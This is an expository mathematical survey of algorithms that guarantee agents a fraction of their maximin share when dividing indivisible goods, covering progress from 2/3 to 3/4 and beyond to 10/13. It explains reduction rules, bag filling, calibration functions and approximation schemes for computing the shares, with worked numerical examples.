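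The other agent still has goods worth 89, which is enough. With more agents, however, the excess can add up. The last of n agents can be sure only that the goods left for her are worth at least

$$n-(n-1)\cdot\frac{3\alpha}{2}.$$

For four agents and α = 3/4, this is 5/8, which is below the target. Setting the expression equal to α gives α = 2n/(3n − 1), the factor that Barman and Krishnamurthy proved with envy cycles. The bag-filling algorithm also reaches this factor if it uses 2n/(3n − 1) as the target throughout, because bags before the last are easier to fill and reductions only lower the number of agents, which makes the condition easier to meet. The factor approaches 2/3 as n grows.

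The original argument reaches 3/4 only if the last good in each bag is worth at most 1/4, but removing pairs guarantees only that it is worth less than 3/8. Garg and colleagues considered counting every good worth between 1/4 and 3/4 to someone as medium. If there are more than 2n medium goods, the pigeonhole argument extends to sets of three. If there are at most n, each can start its own bag as before.

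They found no simple rule for numbers in between. The two least valuable medium goods may be worth only about 1/2 together, so perhaps no agent would accept the pair. Starting each bag with two medium goods could make some bags worth more than a full share to an agent who doesn't get them. If each bag starts with only one, the small goods may run out while medium goods remain, and these are too large to add safely.

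## From two thirds to three quarters

Ghodsi and colleagues showed that every agent can always receive 3/4 of her maximin share, before Garg and colleagues simplified the proof of 2/3. They dealt with the medium-sized goods by building most agents' bundles in two steps. The first step gives the agent goods worth at least 1/2 of her share, and the second adds enough small goods to bring her to 3/4. Garg and Taki later reached the same fraction with a much simpler algorithm, which orders the goods and starts every bag with two of them.

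### Grouping the agents

Suppose every share is 1 and no valid reduction is possible for a target of 3/4. Then nobody values a single good at 3/4 or more. Ghodsi and colleagues also use a reduction that removes several agents together. If each agent in a group can take a pair of goods worth at least 3/4 to her, and nobody outside the group values any of these pairs at more than 1, the whole group can leave with these pairs.

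The first instalments divide the agents into three groups:

1. The algorithm links each agent to the goods she values at 1/2 or more and finds a maximum matching. As in the divide-and-match procedure, the matching identifies agents who can each take a linked good while everyone else values all of these goods at less than 1/2. These agents form the first group.
2. The algorithm then joins smaller goods into pairs. It joins two goods if an agent who is still unmatched, or who competes with one, values them at 1/2 or more together. Each new pair allows one more agent to be matched. The second group consists of agents who receive a good or a pair that nobody in the third group values at 1/2 or more.
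3. Everyone else is in the third group. Some of these agents also hold a good or a pair worth at least 1/2 to them, but they may have to give it up later.

After forming each of the first two groups, the algorithm checks whether one more good would bring any member's bundle to 3/4. If so, that member takes the good and leaves. By the end of this phase, no single loose good would bring the bundle of anyone still in these two groups to 3/4. Each agent in the third group values at most one loose good at 1/4 or more.

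The second instalments come from bag filling. A bag is ready when it would complete someone's bundle or give an agent without a first instalment something worth at least 1/2. If several agents want the bag, the algorithm serves them in this order:

- agents in the third group who hold nothing and value none of the group's holdings at 1/2 or more;
- agents in the first group, then those in the second;
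- agents in the third group who hold a first instalment;
- agents in the third group who hold nothing but value another member's holding at 1/2 or more.

An agent of the first kind keeps the bag as her first instalment and waits for a second. An agent of the last kind takes the bag and the other member's holding, and that member waits for a new holding. Within a group, an agent who envies another agent's first instalment goes before that agent. Such an order exists because the algorithm picks the most valuable of the largest matchings, which leaves no envy cycles.

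To see how the order helps, consider an agent in the first group who needs ε more to reach 3/4. Her first instalment is worth 3/4 − ε to her, and ε is at most 1/4. Suppose another member of her group takes a bag while she waits.

If the other agent comes earlier in the order, our agent does not envy that agent's first instalment, so she values it at 3/4 − ε or less. She values the bag at less than 2ε, because it was worth less than ε to her without its last good, and that good is worth less than ε. If the other agent comes later, the first instalment may be worth almost 3/4 to our agent, but the bag is worth less than ε to her, or she would have taken it herself. In both cases, the other agent's goods are worth less than 3/4 + ε to our agent, which is at most one full share.

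This calculation does not cover the agents who each left with two goods before the bag filling. Our agent may value such a pair at more than 1. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore colour the goods by how large they can be and count how many of each colour fit into her MMS partition. For some agents in the second group, they need four colours.

The same paper also covers four agents and non-additive valuations. Ghodsi and colleagues believed that using more than three groups might give a guarantee of 1 − ε, with ε depending on the number of agents. This would require reductions for larger sets of goods and a more complicated count.

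### Four removal rules

Garg and Taki's algorithm starts from an ordered instance in which every share is 1. As long as some agent values one of the following four sets at 3/4 or more, the algorithm gives her that set and removes her. Each time, it uses the first rule in the table that applies, then renumbers the remaining goods and sets n to the number of remaining agents.

| Rule | Goods removed | Why an agent who stays loses nothing | Once no rule applies |
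|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g_1$ | It belongs to only one bundle of her MMS partition. | Every good is worth less than 3/4. |
| 2 | $g_n$, $g_{n+1}$ | One of her bundles contains two of the top n + 1 goods. | Every good after $g_n$ is worth less than 3/8. |
| 3 | $g_{2n-1}$, $g_{2n}$, $g_{2n+1}$ | One of her bundles contains three of the top 2n + 1 goods. | Every good after $g_{2n}$ is worth less than 1/4. |
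| 4 | $g_1$, $g_{2n+1}$ | The two goods are worth less than 1 to her. | $g_1$ and any good after $g_{2n}$ are worth less than 3/4 together. |

The first three rules are safe for any target. Rule 3 extends the pigeonhole argument for pairs to three goods.

Rule 4 is safe only once rules 1 and 3 no longer apply, because $g_1$ may be very valuable and the two goods may come from different bundles. At that point, every agent values $g_1$ at less than 3/4 and $g_{2n+1}$ at less than 1/4. The pair is then worth less than a full share to each agent, who can merge what is left of the two bundles, as in the earlier argument for pairs.

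In the running example, each share is 9, so the target is 6.75. At first, only rule 4 applies, because $g_1$ and $g_7$ are worth 5 + 2 = 7 to everyone. If A takes them, rule 4 applies again with two agents left. The most valuable remaining good is $g_2$ and the fifth most valuable is $g_6$. B values them at 5 + 2 = 7 and takes them. C gets everything else, which she values at 15.

### Bags with two goods

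When no rule applies and agents remain, there are at least 2n goods. If there were fewer, an agent's favourite good would be worth a full share to her, so rule 1 would apply.

The algorithm prepares n bags. Bag k contains $g_k$ and $g_{2n+1-k}$, so the most valuable good goes with the least valuable of the top 2n, the second most valuable with the second least, and so on. The algorithm then uses the remaining goods to fill one bag at a time, as in the method for 2/3, but with a target of 3/4.

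Starting each bag with two goods uses up all the goods that are too large to add last. We still have to show that the remaining goods do not run out, and the argument depends on how an agent values the starting bags.

The usual bag-filling argument covers agents who value every starting bag at 1 or less. If such an agent values a bag at 3/4 or more from the start, someone takes it before any loose goods are added. Any other bag is worth less than 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 to her when someone else takes it. The untouched bags are also worth at most 1 each to her, so the next bag and the remaining loose goods are together worth at least 1 to her.

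An agent may value a starting bag at more than 1, since a bag can be worth almost 3/4 + 3/8 = 9/8. If she values bag k at more than 1, she values $g_k$ at more than 5/8, because its partner is worth less than 3/8 to her, and so she values $g_1$ at more than 5/8 too. Rule 4 no longer applies, so every loose good is worth less than 3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8 to her. When others fill bags with loose goods, those bags exceed the target by less than 1/8 in her view.

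Let L be the number of starting bags that she values at less than 3/4, and let x be the total value they lack. Others can take at most L − 1 of these low bags before she gets one, so there is enough for her if she values the loose goods at

$$x+\frac{L-1}{8}$$

or more.

To prove this, Garg and Taki have her rearrange her MMS partition so that each starting bag worth between 3/4 and 1 is a bundle by itself. If the bag's two goods came from different bundles, she merges the rest of those bundles, as in rule 4. In the simplest case, the goods from the low bags then lie in L other bundles. These goods are worth 3L/4 − x in total, and the L bundles together are worth at least L, so the loose goods in them are worth at least x + L/4.

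The partition may instead put some goods from the bags worth more than 1 into these L bundles, where they replace loose goods. Each of these goods is worth less than 3/8. Moving one leaves another bundle with only one of the top 2n goods, and that bundle must have more than 1/4 in loose goods to reach 1. Each move therefore lowers the total value of loose goods by less than 1/8. That total must also exceed 1/4 times the number of bundles left with only one top good. From these two bounds, Garg and Taki show that the loose goods are worth at least x + L/8. They treat low bags that contain a good worth more than 5/8 separately and get the same result.

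### Where the extra 1/(12n) comes from

The loose goods are thus worth 1/8 more than the proof requires. Garg and Taki use this surplus to raise the target to 3/4 + γ, for a small γ.

With the higher target, the goods in rule 4 can be worth almost 1 + 4γ/3 to an agent who stays, so removing them may lower her maximin share slightly. To compensate, the proof adds a dummy good, an imaginary good worth 4γ/3 that no agent receives. It also adds dummy goods worth 3γ/2 when it rearranges her MMS partition, and dummy goods worth γ for certain low bags.

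If n now stands for the original number of agents, there are at most n dummy goods, and together they are worth at most 3γn/2. Removing them from the calculation is harmless if this total is no more than the surplus of 1/8, so γ can be as large as 1/(12n). The gain shrinks as n grows because a fixed surplus has to cover a small loss for each agent.

Rule 4 depends on the shares being exactly 1, but Garg and Taki have a version that guarantees 3/4 without requiring the shares' values.

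### Normalised instances

Akrami and colleagues shortened the proof by normalising the instance so that each agent has an MMS partition whose n bundles she values at exactly 1 each.

The algorithm normalises an instance by taking one MMS partition for each agent and dividing her value for each good by her value for the bundle that contains it. If one of three agents values five goods at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, her maximin share is 3, and one of her MMS partitions is {3}, {3, 2} and {2, 2}, with bundles worth 3, 5 and 4. Her new values for the goods, in the same order, are 1, 3/5, 2/5, 1/2 and 1/2. The third good is now worth less to her than each of the last two, so the algorithm has to order the instance again.

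Normalisation preserves the guarantee because every bundle in the agent's partition was worth at least her maximin share. No good gains value relative to that share, so a bundle worth 3/4 in the normalised instance is worth at least 3/4 of her share in the original one.

In a normalised instance, two goods worth more than 1 together cannot be in the same bundle of an MMS partition. If an agent values bag k at more than 1, then any of the top k goods and any other good up to $g_{2n+1-k}$ are also worth more than 1 together. The top k goods must therefore be in k different bundles, and the 2n + 1 − 2k goods from $g_{k+1}$ to $g_{2n+1-k}$ must be in the other n − k bundles. One of these bundles contains at least three of these goods, so the least valuable of them is worth at most 1/3.

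Since $g_{2n+1-k}$ is worth no more than that good, it is worth at most 1/3, and $g_k$ is worth more than 2/3. Rule 4 now limits every loose good to less than 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12, instead of 1/8.

### The shorter count

Suppose the algorithm runs out of loose goods while an agent who values some starting bag at more than 1 is still waiting. Her values for all the bags sum to exactly n. Akrami and colleagues derive a contradiction by counting the goods in two ways.

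A starting bag is heavy if it is worth more than 1 to her and low if it is worth less than 3/4. Let H and L be the numbers of heavy and low bags. A low bag ends up worth less than 3/4 + 1/12 = 5/6. The other bags receive no loose goods, because she would accept them as they are.

Now suppose that each $g_k$ had a less valuable partner, from the bag s places earlier. Let s be the smallest shift for which no such pair is worth more than 1. The large goods in the heavy bags can then be paired with the smaller goods of heavy bags at least s places earlier, so that at most s pairs are worth more than 1. Each of those is worth less than 3/4 + 1/3 = 13/12. The heavy bags are therefore worth less than H + s/12 in total, and adding up all the bags gives

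$$n\;<\;\Bigl(H+\frac{s}{12}\Bigr)+\frac{5L}{6}+(n-H-L),$$

which means that L is less than s/2.

The second count shows that the loose goods are worth more than s/4. With a shift of only s − 1, some pair is still worth more than 1. If $g_k$ is the larger good in that pair, the top k goods must be in k different bundles of her MMS partition. Among the rest of the top 2n goods, only the last k − s can share a bundle with any of these k goods. At least s of the k bundles therefore contain just one of the top 2n goods. That good is worth less than 3/4, so each of those s bundles must contain loose goods worth more than 1/4.

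But the low bags cannot have received that much. In the first heavy bag, the larger good is worth more than 2/3, and the smaller good is worth more than 1/4 because the larger is worth less than 3/4. Every earlier bag contains a good worth more than 2/3, and every later bag contains two goods worth more than 1/4 each, so each low bag was worth more than 1/2 at the start. Each therefore received less than 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3 in loose goods. Together the low bags received less than L/3, which is less than s/6, but the loose goods are worth more than s/4. This is impossible, so the agent must receive a bag.

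### A better factor for few agents

With dummy goods and a more careful version of this count, Akrami and colleagues raised the guarantee to

$$\frac34+\min\left(\frac1{36},\ \frac{3}{16n-4}\right).$$

The part that depends on n comes from agents who value every starting bag at 1 or less. Let the target be 3/4 + δ. Each of the other n − 1 agents may cost such an agent up to 4δ/3 more than a full share, either through a dummy good or through an overfilled bag. The last bag needs only 3/4 + δ, which leaves 1/4 − δ to cover these losses. The condition

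$$(n-1)\cdot\frac{4\delta}{3}\ \le\ \frac14-\delta$$

gives δ ≤ 3/(16n − 4). The limit of 1/36 comes from the agents who value some starting bag at more than 1.

| Agents | Garg and Taki | Akrami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7667 | 7/9, or 0.7778 |
| 10 | 0.7583 | 10/13, or 0.7692 |
| 100 | 0.7508 | 0.7519 |

### An example that limits the algorithm to three quarters

Akrami and colleagues also gave an example in which the algorithm cannot do much better. All n agents have the same valuation. There are two goods of each whole-number value from n to 2n − 1, and another n − 1 goods worth n each. Each agent's maximin share is 4n − 2.

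For four agents, the goods are worth 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The bundles 7 + 7, 6 + 4 + 4, 6 + 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 + 4 are all worth 14, so every share is 14. The sets in the four removal rules are worth the following amounts:

- Rule 1: 7.
- Rule 2: 6 + 5 = 11.
- Rule 3: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.
- Rule 4: 7 + 4 = 11.

If the algorithm uses any of these rules, someone receives a bundle worth at most 12. With a target above 12, no rule applies, and the algorithm moves on to filling bags. The bags start as 7 + 4, 7 + 4, 6 + 5 and 6 + 5, each worth 11. Adding a loose good would raise a bag to 15, but there are only three loose goods for four bags, so the last agent cannot reach the target. Whatever the target, the algorithm cannot guarantee more than 12/14 of a share here.

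For n agents, the most valuable removable set is worth 3n, and every starting bag is worth 3n − 1. There are again only n − 1 loose goods, so the algorithm guarantees at most

$$\frac{3n}{4n-2}=\frac34+\frac{3}{8n-4}.$$

This is 5/6 for five agents, about 0.789 for ten and about 0.754 for a hundred. It tends to 3/4 as n grows, so no analysis of this algorithm could prove a constant factor above 3/4 for every n. The example limits only this algorithm, because its agents have the same valuation and can all receive their full shares from any MMS partition. For four agents, this means putting the two most valuable goods together, but the algorithm puts them in separate bags.

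Akrami and Garg point out that the example goes back to research on scheduling. In *Scheduling to Maximize the Minimum Processor Finish Time in a Multiprocessor System*, Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston (1982) studied how to assign tasks to identical processors so that the first processor to finish runs for as long as possible. If tasks are goods and processing times are values, this is the problem of finding an MMS partition. Deuermeyer et al. analysed the worst case of Graham's rule, which the envy-cycle algorithm follows when all agents have the same values. In the example with four agents, the rule first produces four bundles worth 11 each, then raises three of them to 15, leaving the fourth at 11.

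Improving on 3/4 by an amount that does not vanish as n grows therefore requires different removal rules or a different way of filling the bags. Garg and Taki had suggested trying to extend their approach to 4/5, but expected this to be difficult because up to 3n large goods could remain after the removals, and bags that started with three of them might be worth much more than a full share.

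## Past three quarters: reductions that cost the other agents a little

The removal rules in the last section kept every remaining agent's share intact, apart from small losses that Garg and Taki covered with dummy goods. Akrami and Garg let the shares fall but limited the loss, which gave a factor of 3/4 + 3/3836, or about 0.7508. Ghodsi and colleagues had proved 3/4, and no one had since proved a larger constant for every number of agents, as Akrami (2024) notes in *Share-Based and Envy-Based Approaches to Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*. Heidari and colleagues point out that Akrami and Garg's analysis is tight for that algorithm, so a better factor required a new one. The algorithm by Heidari and colleagues reaches 10/13, or about 0.7692.

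### How far a share can fall

Suppose every agent's maximin share is 1 and the target is 3/4 + ε. The rule that removes $g_1$ and $g_{2n+1}$ is again the difficulty, because with a target above 3/4 the pair may be worth slightly more than 1 to an agent who stays. Dummy goods can make up for the excess only if ε shrinks as n grows.

Akrami and Garg proved that an agent's share never falls below 1 − 4ε, however often the algorithm uses this rule. Each use removes a heavy good, worth less than 3/4 + ε, and a light good, worth less than 1/4 + ε/3. A remaining agent takes the bundles of her MMS partition that have lost goods, sorts them into groups, and merges what is left of certain groups into single bundles. In one of the costliest groups, three bundles have each lost a heavy good and a fourth has lost three light goods. Together they still contain more than

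$$3\left(\frac14-\varepsilon\right)+\left(1-3\left(\frac14+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)\right)=1-4\varepsilon.$$

Three agents have left with these goods, and merging four bundles into one leaves three fewer bundles, so she still has as many as she needs. Each merged bundle includes only the losses from its own group, so losses do not accumulate from one removal to the next.

In this phase, the algorithm also uses the rules for one good and for three goods, but not the rule for $g_n$ and $g_{n+1}$. Akrami and Garg add a rule for the four goods $g_{3n-2}$ to $g_{3n+1}$, which is safe by the same pigeonhole argument as the rule for three. The algorithm then normalises the remaining instance, which restores every share to 1 but raises the target to 3/4 + δ, where δ = 4ε/(1 − 4ε).

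### Agents with large loose goods

The algorithm could now fill bags that start with two goods, as before. But each filled bag could again be worth up to 4δ/3 more than a full share to a waiting agent, which is too much when there are many agents.

Akrami and Garg call an agent problematic if she values no starting bag at more than 1 but values $g_{2n+1}$ at 1/4 − 5δ or more. In the example that limits the older algorithm to 3/4, every agent is problematic. Their algorithm handles the instance in one of two ways, depending on whether the proportion of problematic agents exceeds

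$$\frac{1/4-\delta}{1/4+\delta/3},$$

which is about 98% for the δ they eventually use.

If the proportion is no higher than this, the algorithm fills the two-good bags and gives problematic agents priority whenever several agents accept a bag. A problematic agent who is still waiting values any bag that went to someone outside her group at less than 3/4 + δ, since otherwise she would have had priority for it. Even if only 2% of the bags go to outsiders, their shortfall below a full share offsets the excess in the slightly overfilled bags that went to her own group. Agents who value $g_{2n+1}$ at less than 1/4 − 5δ and no starting bag at more than 1 never value a bag filled for someone else at more than a full share. For those who value some starting bag at more than 1, the counting argument by Akrami and colleagues still works if δ is at most 0.011.

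If more than 98% of agents are problematic, the others have priority. The algorithm first gives away any two-good starting bags that someone accepts. It then applies a new rule, under which an agent who values $g_1$ and $g_2$ together at or above the target takes both and leaves.

Giving one agent the two best goods solves the example that the older algorithm failed on, even though it looks wasteful. In the version with four agents, each agent's share is 14. With a target of 13, one agent leaves with 7 + 7, and the others receive 6 + 4 + 4, 6 + 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 + 4, so everyone gets her full share.

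These last three bundles are the new starting bags. Once the rule for the top two goods no longer applies, the algorithm uses the rules for three and four goods again. It then puts $g_k$, $g_{2n+1-k}$ and $g_{2n+k}$ into bag k.

This still leaves plenty of value for the few agents who are not problematic. One of them may value a bundle that went to another member of her small group at almost 3/2 + 2δ, but she values every bundle that went to a problematic agent at less than 3/4 + δ, and problematic agents received more than 98% of the bundles.

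### Why the gain is so small

For problematic agents, the new rule is expensive. Before the algorithm first uses it, nobody accepts any starting bag, so $g_1$ and $g_{2n}$ together are worth less than 3/4 + δ. A problematic agent values $g_{2n+1}$ at 1/4 − 5δ or more, so she values $g_1$ at less than 1/2 + 6δ. If the two removed goods came from different bundles of her MMS partition, she merges the remainders, which are worth at least

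$$2-2\left(\frac12+6\delta\right)=1-12\delta.$$

When several pairs leave, she again merges the damaged bundles two at a time, so her share never falls below 1 − 12δ.

If she values every three-good starting bag at no more than this reduced share, ordinary bag filling works. Suppose instead that she values some starting bag at more. Its two larger goods are worth less than 3/4 + δ together, because the rule for the top two goods no longer applies. Its smallest good must then be worth more than 1/4 − 13δ. A similar subtraction shows that its middle good is worth more than 3/8 − (12 + 5/6)δ. Every earlier bag has one good at least as valuable as that middle good and two at least as valuable as the smallest, so it is worth more than

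$$\left(\frac38-\Bigl(12+\frac56\Bigr)\delta\right)+2\left(\frac14-13\delta\right)=\frac78-\Bigl(38+\frac56\Bigr)\delta.$$

The proof requires her to accept all these bags without any extra goods, so this must be at least 3/4 + δ. The largest possible δ is 3/956. The proof starts with 1/8 to spare, but each estimate uses up several multiples of δ, and the total is almost 40δ. Converting δ to ε divides it by about four, which gives ε = 3/3836, or about 0.0008.

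### Choosing the smallest possible last good

Heidari and colleagues improved on 3/4 by about 25 times the previous gain. Their first change was to how a rule selects the goods it removes. In earlier rules, every good was specified by its rank. The new rules fix all but the last good, then add the lowest-ranked good that still makes the bundle acceptable to some agent.

| Fixed goods | Last good ranked after | Phase | Can lower a share |
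|---|---|---|---|
| none | any rank | primary | no |
| $g_n$ | $g_n$ | both | no |
| $g_{2n-1}$, $g_{2n}$ | $g_{2n}$ | both | no |
| $g_1$ | $g_{2n}$ | primary | yes |
| $g_{3n-2}$ to $g_{3n}$ | $g_{3n}$ | secondary | no |
| $g_{4n-3}$ to $g_{4n}$ | $g_{4n}$ | secondary | no |
| $g_1$ | $g_1$ | secondary | yes |

The algorithm always begins with the primary reductions and uses the secondary ones only in some instances. In each phase, it first tries the rules that cannot lower a share.

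In the following example, a reduction lowers an agent's share. Three agents all value one good at 98, six goods at 33 each and 94 goods at 1 each. An agent can divide these into one bundle with the good worth 98 and 32 of the smallest goods, and two bundles that each have three goods worth 33 and 31 of the smallest. Each bundle is worth 130, so each agent's share is 130 and the target is 100.

Only the rule that combines $g_1$ with a good after $g_6$ applies. The rule adds $g_7$, worth 33, because $g_1$ and $g_8$ together are worth only 99. One agent leaves with goods worth 131, and the remaining goods are worth 259. The other two agents can no longer make two bundles worth 130 each, so their shares fall to 129.

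The other agents get something in return, because no good is worth more than 1 but less than 33. If $g_8$ had been worth anything from 2 to 32, the rule would have chosen $g_8$ or a later good. The removed pair would then have been worth at most 130, and the other agents would have lost nothing.

The same holds in general. When shares are scaled to 1, removing $g_1$ and $g_x$ can lower an agent's share only if she values the pair at more than 1. But she values $g_1$ and $g_{x+1}$ together at less than 10/13, since otherwise the rule would have chosen a later good. She therefore values $g_x$ at over 3/13 more than $g_{x+1}$. The earlier rules also limit her values for $g_1$ and $g_x$ to 10/13 and 10/39, so no good is worth between 1/39 and 3/13 to her. Any small good added to a bag later is worth less than 1/39 to her, so it can push the bag only slightly past the target.

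### Bundles without owners

The second change lets the algorithm decide later who receives the removed bundles. Let n be the number of agents left after the primary reductions. Heidari and colleagues call an agent green if she values the remaining good ranked 2n + 1 at 3/13 or more, and red otherwise. The algorithm gives one colour priority, and the proof requires this priority to apply to the reductions too. But the colours depend on which goods remain after the reductions.

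The algorithm therefore sets bundles aside without assigning them. At each step, it only checks that every bundle can still be matched to a different agent who accepts it. After the last primary reduction, it colours all the original agents and matches the bundles to as many agents of the favoured colour as possible.

In an example by Heidari and colleagues, with five agents and seventeen goods, the primary reductions set aside three bundles.

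| Bundle | Agents who accept it | Final owner |
|---|---|---|
| $g_9$, $g_{10}$, $g_{13}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $g_4$, $g_5$ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| $g_1$, $g_{16}$ | 1, 5 | 5 |

In the second step, the algorithm could not pair $g_4$ with $g_6$ instead of $g_5$, because only agent 1 would accept that pair, and agent 1 is also the only agent who accepts the first bundle. Two agents remain after the reductions, so the colours depend on the fifth most valuable remaining good, which is $g_8$. Agent 3 values it at 4/19, just below 3/13, and is the only red agent. Red agents have priority here, so she gets $g_4$ and $g_5$, although any agent would have accepted them.

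After this step, no waiting agent of the favoured colour accepts a bundle given to an agent of the other colour. If she did, she could replace its owner, and the matching would serve one more agent of her colour. The replacement never invalidates the reductions, because the algorithm always uses the highest-priority rule and the latest possible last good for which a full matching exists.

### Marking down the values

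The third change is a way to account for the lost shares. A calibration function lowers an agent's values for some goods without changing their order. Heidari and colleagues use these functions only in the proof, so they don't affect the allocation. Since a lowered value is never higher than the real one, any bag that reaches the target with the lowered values also reaches it with the real ones.

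In the example with three agents, the function lowers 98 to 94 and 33 to 32 and leaves the goods worth 1 unchanged. An agent's share is now 126. One of her three bundles is worth 94 + 32 = 126 and the other two are each worth 96 + 31 = 127, and she cannot make three bundles worth 127 because they would need a total of 381 and the goods total only 380. The removed pair is worth 94 + 32 = 126, exactly one marked-down share, so removing it is safe. The two remaining agents can each divide the rest into two bundles worth 127. The proof starts from a slightly lower share, and no reduction lowers it further.

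Let s be the amount by which an agent's value for the removed $g_1$ exceeds 29/39. The function lowers the largest goods by at most 3s, medium ones by at most 3s/2, and somewhat smaller ones by at most s, and does not change the smallest. It also sets a minimum value for each size, so a bundle with one, two or three of the affected goods either loses at most 3s or is still worth at least 1 − 3s. Four affected goods alone are worth at least 1 − 3s. Since s is less than 1/39, the agent's maximin share after the reduction is always above 12/13.

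Akrami and Garg recorded only how far a share could fall. A calibration function also preserves information about individual goods, such as the gap below 3/13, and can differ between agents.

### Two cases

The algorithm gives red agents priority if at least $n/\sqrt2$ (about 71%) of the original $n$ agents are green, and gives green agents priority otherwise. A simple counting argument proves the guarantee for whichever colour has priority.

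Suppose that red has priority and a red agent never receives a bundle. She values each bundle that went to a green agent at less than 10/13 and each bundle that went to another red agent at less than 20/13. The goods are then worth less than

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{10}{13}+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)\cdot\frac{20}{13}\right)n\approx 0.995\,n$$

to her in total. This is impossible, because she can divide them into n bundles worth at least 1 each.

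When green has priority, a waiting green agent values each bundle that went to a red agent at less than 10/13, and each bundle that went to another green agent at no more than 14/13. The second limit is lower than 20/13 because she values $g_{2n+1}$ at 3/13 or more. The rule that removes $g_1$ with a good after $g_{2n}$ no longer applies, so she values $g_1$ at less than 7/13 and any two remaining goods at less than 14/13. Similar arguments cover the goods removed earlier and the filled bags. Her values then add up to less than 0.987n, which is again impossible. The threshold of $n/\sqrt2$ makes the two counts equally strong, as each works for any factor up to about 0.7735.

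The other colour is harder, and the fourth change, a new choice of starting bags, helps there.

### When most agents are green

In this case, the algorithm continues with the secondary reductions. Once none applies, every good from $g_2$ on is worth less than 5/13 to each remaining agent. This bound falls to 10/39 for goods after $g_{2n}$, to 5/26 after $g_{3n}$ and to 2/13 after $g_{4n}$, where n is now the number of remaining agents.

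Bag k starts with $g_k$, $g_{n+k}$ and $g_{3n+1-k}$. The algorithm fills the bags from the last to the first. If nobody accepts bag k, the algorithm adds $g_{3n+k}$, then goods ranked after $g_{4n}$. If those run out, it adds the most valuable good not yet in a bag. This order reserves, for each bag, one of the larger goods left out of the initial bags.

In the example with three agents, both remaining agents value the fifth good at 33, which is above 3/13 of 130, so both are green. No secondary reduction applies. The second bag starts with three goods worth 33 each, or 99, and one good worth 1 brings it to exactly 100. The last agent gets everything else, worth 159. Her share had fallen by 1, but the other agent's bag was worth 29 less than her reduced share.

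The secondary rule that combines $g_1$ with any other good can also lower a share. Consider a green agent whose share falls for the first time at this stage. She values the removed $g_1$ at 1/2 + t, where t is less than 1/26, and her share remains at least 1 − 2t. She also has a gap, with no goods worth between 7/26 − t and 1/2 − t. Since $g_2$ is worth less than 5/13 to her, it must lie below the gap, and so must every later good. From the second bag on, the three starting goods and $g_{3n+k}$ are together worth at most

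$$3\left(\frac{7}{26}-t\right)+\frac{5}{26}=1-3t,$$

which is less than her reduced share. With a factor above 10/13, this bound would exceed 1 − 2t for small t.

Heidari and colleagues treat the other green agents in three cases, depending on whether their shares fell only during the primary reductions, in both phases, or not at all. They use lowered values where necessary, and they apply calibration functions in succession for an agent whose share fell in both phases. These arguments would work for factors up to 27/35, or about 0.7714.

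### When fewer agents are green

If fewer than 71% of the agents are green, the algorithm skips the secondary reductions and starts bag k with $g_k$ and $g_{n+k}$. Garg and Taki had instead paired the most valuable good with the least valuable of the top 2n, as had Akrami and Garg in their own two-good bags. The new bags are less even in value, but every agent ranks them in the same order, with the first bag at the top.

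A red agent values each loose good at less than 3/13. A filled bag is worth less than 10/13 to her before its last good goes in, so it ends up worth less than 10/13 + 3/13 = 1. Only bags that start out worth more than 1 to her can end up worth more than 1, and these heavy bags come first in the order.

Suppose first that her share has not fallen. The proof sets aside acceptable starting bags whose removal leaves her share intact, and normalises her values for the rest. Let n be the number of bags left, x the number of heavy ones and u her value for the first loose good. She values $g_1$ at less than 10/13 − u, because the rule for that pair does not apply, and the smaller good in a heavy bag at less than 5/13. The x heavy bags and the n − x others are then worth less than

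$$x\left(\frac{15}{13}-u\right)+(n-x)\left(\frac{10}{13}+u\right)=\frac{10}{13}\left(n+\frac{x}{2}\right)+(n-2x)\,u$$

in total. If at most half the bags are heavy, u < 3/13 keeps this from exceeding n. If between half and three fifths are heavy, the last term is zero or negative, and the rest is at most 10/13 × 1.3n, which is exactly n. She values the goods at n, so the algorithm can't have run out before serving her.

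If there are more heavy bags than that, the proof uses her MMS partition. The larger good in a heavy bag is too valuable to share one of her bundles with any of the next n goods. These n goods must therefore fit into the other n − x bundles, so many bundles contain at least three of them. The smaller goods in the heavy bags are then worth at most 1/3 each on average, instead of 5/13, which keeps the total below n.

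A similar counting argument with lowered values also works for red agents whose shares fell, for factors up to 10/13. No larger factor satisfies all the conditions in the proof.

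## Finding the allocation when the shares themselves are hard to compute

The algorithm with which Huang and Zhou proved the record guarantee of 7/9 takes each agent's maximin share as an input, and nobody knows a fast way to compute these shares. Running such an algorithm in practice requires either a good estimate of the shares or a method that doesn't use them.

### Why a single share is hard to compute

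Computing a share is hard even with two agents, because doing so would solve the NP-complete partition problem of deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Unless the numbers are very large, a computer can handle the two-agent case by listing every sum the goods can make, but with many agents the problem is hard even when the numbers are small.

Finding an MMS partition is the same as assigning jobs to identical machines so that the first machine to finish runs for as long as possible, a problem that arises in planning the maintenance of aircraft engines. Graham's rule guarantees only 3/4 of the longest possible time. *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Maximizing the Minimum Machine Completion-Time* (Woeginger, 1997) gave the first polynomial-time method that, for any fixed ε > 0, finds a partition whose least valuable bundle is worth at least 1 −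 ε times the maximin share.

Alon, Azar and colleagues, in *Approximation Schemes for Scheduling on Parallel Machines*, describe a later version that works for many scheduling goals. In terms of goods, with a for the average value of a bundle, it has five steps:

1. Make any good worth a or more a bundle by itself, set it aside and recompute a for the rest.
2. Choose a whole number λ. Round the value of every good worth more than a/λ up to a multiple of a/λ².
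3. Replace all the smaller goods with packages worth a/λ each, with about the same total value.
4. Find the best partition of the rounded goods and packages.
5. Put the original goods back. The small goods take the places of the packages, and each bundle gets at most two packages' worth less of them than planned.

In the running example, agent A's average is 9. With λ = 3, only the goods worth 5 and 4 count as large, and rounding to multiples of 1 does not change them. The other nine goods are worth 18 in total and become six packages worth 3 each. The best partition puts the two large goods in one bundle and three packages in each of the other two. The small goods can replace the packages as 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 and 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1, which gives A's MMS partition.

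Step 4 is manageable because the rounded goods have at most λ² different values and a bundle needs at most 2λ goods. This gives at most $\lambda^{4\lambda}$ kinds of bundle, regardless of the number of goods, and the algorithm only has to decide how many of each kind to make.

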